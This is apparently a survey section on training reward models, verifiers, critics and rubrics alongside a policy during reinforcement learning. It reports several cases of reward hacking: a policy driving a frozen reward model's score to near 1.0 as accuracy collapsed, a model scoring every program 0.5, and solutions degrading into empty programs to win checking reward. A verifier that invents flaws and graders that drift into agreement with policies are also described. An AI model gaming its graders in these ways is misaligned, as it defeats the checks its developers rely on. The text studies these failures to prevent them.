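A grader learns from one set of outputs, but training then moves the policy towards different ones, so a frozen grader can become less useful. The policy may start to write outputs that the grader overrates. It may also improve until the grader gives every rollout the same score, which gives GRPO no learning signal. One remedy is to keep training the grader on the policy's latest outputs, but this requires correct labels for them. If the labels come from the grader or the policy, the policy may end up producing wrong answers that the grader marks as correct.

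### Updating a reward model at every step

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared a frozen reward model with one trained alongside the policy. Its reward model has 1.5 billion parameters and is given the reference answer to a mathematics problem as well as the policy's solution. On a fixed test it was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 84.2% for a specialised verifier with 9 billion parameters.

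In the updated version, GRPO first trains the policy on the reward model's scores. The reward model then trains with the Bradley-Terry loss on one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. The correct solution is a rollout that a rule-based checker accepts. In a separate test, 96% of the solutions this checker accepted were correct (345 of 360), but it accepted only 63% of the correct solutions (345 of 549). Because its rejections are too unreliable to supply the incorrect solution, a language model creates one by rewriting the correct solution to end in a wrong answer. The checker then confirms that the answer doesn't match.

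| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Llama 3.2, 1B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Rules only | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Updated reward model | 58.0 | 42.7 |

The figures are average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks. For Qwen2.5, the paper reports averages of 54.9 without training and 38.9 with the frozen reward model, but the five scores it lists for each average 54.6 and 29.2.

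With the frozen reward model, the training reward jumped to nearly 1.0 around step 120 as accuracy collapsed. When the reward model was updated during training, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy did not collapse. The updated reward model's own accuracy on the fixed test hardly moved from 89.7%, so the benefit of the updates would not have been visible from that test. Training with the updated reward model beat the rules alone by only 0.5 points, so most of its gain over the frozen model came from preventing the collapse.

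### DeepSeek's proof verifier

A proof in ordinary language can't be checked against an answer key. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, November 2025) describes a system in which one model, the checker, grades proofs. The system uses the checker's verdicts to train a prover to write better proofs, and the new proofs help to retrain the checker.

The developers collected 17,503 contest problems, had an existing DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a sound proof with minor errors or gaps scores 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scores 0. The verifier reads a proof without a reference solution, lists its flaws and gives a score. It learns from this reward:

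reward = 1 − |verifier's score − mathematician's score|

The verifier can earn this reward in full on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the flaws, much like the judges that Lai and colleagues found to be right for the wrong reasons. The developers therefore trained a meta-verifier, using mathematicians' ratings of the verifier's analyses, to check whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating raised the average rating from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the verifier's scores less accurate. But the meta-verifier produced both averages, so the increase isn't independent evidence that the analyses improved.

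The prover starts as a copy of the verifier. It writes a proof, then assesses that proof in the same format as the verifier. Its reward is

0.76 × verifier's score + 0.24 × accuracy of the prover's own score × meta-verifier's rating

The table assumes that the meta-verifier gives the self-assessment full marks.

| Verifier's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
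| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Without this training, the prover tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Under the new reward, the prover earns a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for denying it, and the highest for fixing it before finishing.

As the proofs improve, their remaining flaws get harder to find, so people take longer to label each proof. The developers automated the labeling by running the verifier many times on each proof. When a run reports a flaw, the meta-verifier checks the report several times, and a majority of these checks must confirm it. If enough confirmed reports agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no run finds a genuine flaw, the proof gets a 1. The system discards any other proof or sends it to a mathematician.

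Confirming a flaw is easier than finding it, so running the verifier many times can produce better labels than running it once. If one run has a 10% chance of finding a subtle flaw, 32 independent runs have a 97% chance of finding it at least once (1 − 0.9³²). But if the verifier can't detect a flaw, more runs won't help, and the proof gets a score of 1. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

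For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four problems plus part of a fifth from China's 2024 olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. The system as a whole worked, but the experiments didn't include a frozen verifier for comparison, so they don't show how much the retraining added.

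### What developers did next

DeepSeek later merged the grader and the policy in DeepSeek-V4. Alibaba's Qwen team kept its coding monitor current by updating the monitor's list of shortcuts instead of retraining the monitor.

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, tried to apply DeepSeek's meta-verifier method to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 verifier. They didn't have DeepSeek's meta-verifier, so they used GPT-5.2 to rate the verifier's feedback during training. The feedback barely helped a policy solve more problems. This isn't a direct test of DeepSeek's method, because the use of GPT-5.2 and the smaller verifier may explain the result.

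### One model that solves and checks

If learning to solve problems also taught a model to check solutions, a policy that grades itself would become a better grader without separate training. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) tested this on mathematics with three Qwen2.5 models. One copy of each model trained on solving problems, a second trained only on judging whether its own solutions were correct, and a third alternated between the two tasks. For judging, an answer key supplied the labels, and each batch had equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. The table shows accuracy in percent, with checking measured on another model's solutions.

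| Ability and training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking, before training | 45.6 | 59.8 | 64.5 |
| Checking, trained to solve | 46.0 | 55.2 | 68.8 |
| Checking, trained to check | 62.3 | 65.7 | 69.5 |
| Solving, trained to solve | 20.2 | 28.5 | 38.9 |
| Solving, trained to check | 21.7 | 29.5 | 38.4 |
| Solving, alternating | 22.7 | 29.4 | 40.3 |

Training the smallest model to solve problems barely improved its ability to check solutions, and the same training made the 3-billion-parameter model worse at checking. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that getting better at solving doesn't make a model better at checking. At 7 billion parameters, though, training on solving improved checking nearly as much as training on checking did, so the conclusion may not hold for larger models. Training on checking improved solving about as much as training on solving did, and the 7-billion-parameter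 model's solutions were only a quarter as long. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the best or nearly the best results, but it takes extra computation.

*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, March 2026) simultaneously trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to solve programming problems and to compare its own solutions. Each problem gets four rollouts that write a solution and four that compare two solutions. In a comparison, the model gives each program a score between 0 and 1, and software tests determine whether the true score is 0 or 1. The reward for each score is 1 minus its error if the error is at most 0.2, and zero otherwise.

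Without that threshold, the model learned to score every program about 0.5, which always earns half the reward but doesn't distinguish better programs from worse ones. A more damaging collapse occurred when the model compared pairs of incorrect programs. It could earn a high checking reward by recognising empty or obviously wrong programs, and its own solutions deteriorated into such programs. Singh and colleagues prevented this by training only on pairs with at least one correct program.

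The resulting model solved 2.7 to 2.9 percentage points more problems on two versions of LiveCodeBench than a model that spent all eight rollouts on solutions, and 8.7 points more on CodeContests. Both are sets of competitive programming problems, and each model had one attempt per problem. A version that learned to check programs from examples written before training began did worse on all three tests, even with the same selection method. This is direct evidence that training a verifier on the policy's current outputs helps. In *Putting the Value Back in RL*, Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025) had earlier trained models to label their own rollouts during reinforcement learning, but most of their gains came after training, when the model chose among many solutions.

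### Finding errors in problems the model can't solve

An answer key can show that a solution is wrong, but not where it went wrong. In May 2026, Wu and Raghunathan used reference solutions to train a model to find the mistake. A model that can't find a mistake by itself can often find it by comparing the attempt with a correct solution. They trained the model to give the same feedback without the reference as it gave with it. They also rewarded it separately for correct verdicts, which they checked against the answer key.

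They then had the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 solve a problem, receive feedback and revise its solution, for up to 20 rounds. On about 150 mathematics problems that it had failed in all 32 earlier attempts, the trained verifier raised the final success rate to 5.5%, about twice the rate with an untrained verifier. On somewhat easier problems, success rose from 20.6% to 27.4%. A trained 4-billion-parameter verifier reached 26.4% on the same problems, so the verifier didn't have to be as large as the model solving them.

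The trained verifier could also help train the solver. Wu and Raghunathan took a policy that was no longer improving under ordinary reinforcement learning and continued training it on solutions revised with the verifier's feedback. They froze the verifier at this stage and used it only for feedback, taking the reward from the answer key. The policy's success rate on its first attempt, without any feedback, rose from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest problems and from 36.7% to 47.7% on the easier ones. Continuing the ordinary training instead gave no gain.

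Much of this improvement didn't depend on the trained verifier. Across both groups of problems, the policy's first-attempt success rose from 23.7% to 29.8% when it trained on its own unaided feedback, and to 31.2% when it trained with the verifier. The verifier made a larger difference after 20 rounds of revision, when the success rate was 43.3% with it and 39.4% without it.

### Looking for mistakes on purpose

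A grader can also learn to look for whatever the policy currently gets wrong. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to name the claim in the policy's biography most likely to be false. An external tool then checks that claim against Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. If it is true, the policy gets 1 and the critic gets 0. A biography is free of errors only if its weakest claim is true, so a good critic makes it unnecessary to check every claim.

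For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy writing eight sentences, the share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9% with about 77,000 checks. Checking every claim took about 439,000 checks and reached 86.7%. The next table compares critics in experiments with a 4-billion-parameter policy.

| Critic | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
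| Frozen | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Updated | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |
| Trained with random verdicts from the tool | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |

With the frozen critic, a slightly higher share of the policy's facts were correct, but only because the policy wrote less. With the updated critic, the policy stated nearly four more correct facts and one more wrong one. When random verdicts replaced the tool's, the policy ended up slightly less accurate than before training, so continuing to update the critic was useful only with a reliable check.

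In programming tasks, the critic proposes a test that the policy's program may fail. When the critic was frozen, the share of its tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% within three rounds, while an updated critic's share stayed above 39%. The policy trained with the frozen critic solved 92.1% of HumanEval and the one trained with the updated critic solved 93.3%, a difference of only two problems out of 164.

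*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) proposes REFORM, a method that searches for a reward model's mistakes before reinforcement learning starts. To find good answers that the reward model underrates, REFORM uses a policy trained on human preferences and, at each word, chooses a likely continuation that lowers the reward. To find bad answers that the reward model overrates, it uses a policy trained on reversed preferences and chooses continuations that raise the reward. It keeps the answers that reverse the original ranking, adds them to the training data with the correct labels, and retrains the reward model.

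The search covers only the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss. The labels rest on the assumption that each policy's answers stay good or bad when the search changes their wording. In tests with padding, repetition, capital letters and misspellings, the repaired reward models lost less accuracy on average than ordinary ones, and they did about as well on unaltered answers. But the repair can't protect against every exploit that a policy will find later in training.

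### Rubrics that change with the outputs

A fixed rubric can stop being useful even if nobody exploits it. Once all eight rollouts meet a criterion, it adds the same amount to every reward, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group's mean. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces only criteria of this kind. A language model compares the current outputs and writes up to three new criteria for differences that the rest of the rubric misses. In one example, all eight video scripts included the elements the user had requested. The replacement criterion was whether the story explained its supernatural events, and the scores then ranged from zero to full marks.

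Tian and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy to write video scripts. Its average score rose from 63.7 to 72.0 with fixed rubrics and to 75.8 with changing ones. Criteria that penalised flaws worked better than criteria that rewarded strengths. GPT-5.4 wrote the new criteria and scored the final scripts, so the scores could partly reflect its preferences. However, five doctoral students compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which policy wrote them. Their majority votes favoured the policy trained with changing rubrics in 38 pairs and the one trained with fixed rubrics in 13.

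Changing a rubric can also make training worse. In the same study, two earlier methods for revising rubrics, adapted to this task, produced lower scores than fixed rubrics. Tian and colleagues suggest that such methods may discard criteria that still distinguish good outputs from bad ones. The method in *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes criteria stricter when every output meets them and more lenient when none does. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained this way averaged 61.9 over seven benchmarks, against 59.4 with fixed rubrics. The method also changes how the policy learns, so the gain can't be attributed to the rubrics alone.

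*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains the model that writes the rubrics. This model gets more reward when its rubrics separate the policy's outputs, cover different qualities, resemble a rubric prepared in advance, and help the policy revise its answers. Revised answers have to score better on the prepared rubric, which gives the training a fixed reference. The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy trained on medical questions, as the percentage of available marks earned or of instructions followed completely.

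| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench, hard questions | Other medical questions | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 23.8 | 45.7 | 38.8 |
| Fixed, prepared in advance | 27.8 | 42.2 | 32.5 |
| Changing, with the anchor | 36.6 | 60.5 | 53.9 |
| Changing, without the anchor | 34.0 | 41.7 | 34.5 |

Without the anchor, the policy improved on questions like those in its training but got worse on the other two tests. Ding and colleagues regard the improvement as evidence that rubrics and policy can improve together without outside supervision. The declines suggest that the rubrics became too narrow, although training with fixed rubrics caused similar declines. With an untrained rubric writer, the policy did better on HealthBench than with fixed rubrics but worse than with the full method. The researchers ran each experiment once, and the same DeepSeek model judged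 the policy in training and in these tests, so any flaws in its judging that the policy learned to exploit would also have raised the test scores.

### Can the grader and the policy drift into agreement?

Training two models together can reward agreement instead of accuracy. If a grader's only task is to predict which answers the policy rates as correct, both can get perfect scores on false answers. Song and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem, in which filtering soon stopped helping models that were trained repeatedly on their own accepted answers. An outside check penalizes this kind of agreement, but each design checks only part of what matters.

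| Design | Outside check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Mathematicians' labels in the early rounds | The verifier keeps missing the same flaw |
| V1 | Software tests on every program | The tests accept wrong programs |
| Learning to self-verify | Answer key | Faulty reasoning reaches the right answer |
| Self-trained verification | Reference solutions and an answer key | The verifier invents errors |
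| Cooper | Rule-based checker | The reward model never learns from correct answers that the rules reject |
| RLAC | Wikipedia or software tests | The critic never raises a particular flaw |
| REFORM | Original human preferences | The policy finds a new exploit in training |
| EvoRubrics | Rubrics prepared in advance | The policy exploits the judge that applies them |
| RARE | None during training beyond the fixed judge | The judge and the rubric writer share a bias |

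The checks are strongest in mathematics and programming, where developers need a learned grader least. V1 and Learning to Self-Verify don't use the learned verifier to reward solutions, so a policy can't raise its reward by fooling it. In open-ended work, the check is usually a rubric or another language model, and updating the rubric doesn't fix errors in the judge that applies it. Ding and colleagues warn that a policy and a rubric writer built on the same base model may reinforce each other's biases.

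Outside checks may also have to be frequent. Egashira and colleagues needed an exact checker on every second step to prevent a collapse. Their flawed grader was frozen, though, and one that keeps learning might need fewer checks. DeepSeekMath-V2 worked well with no new human labels in its last two rounds, but two rounds are too few to show how long a verifier can safely label its own training data.
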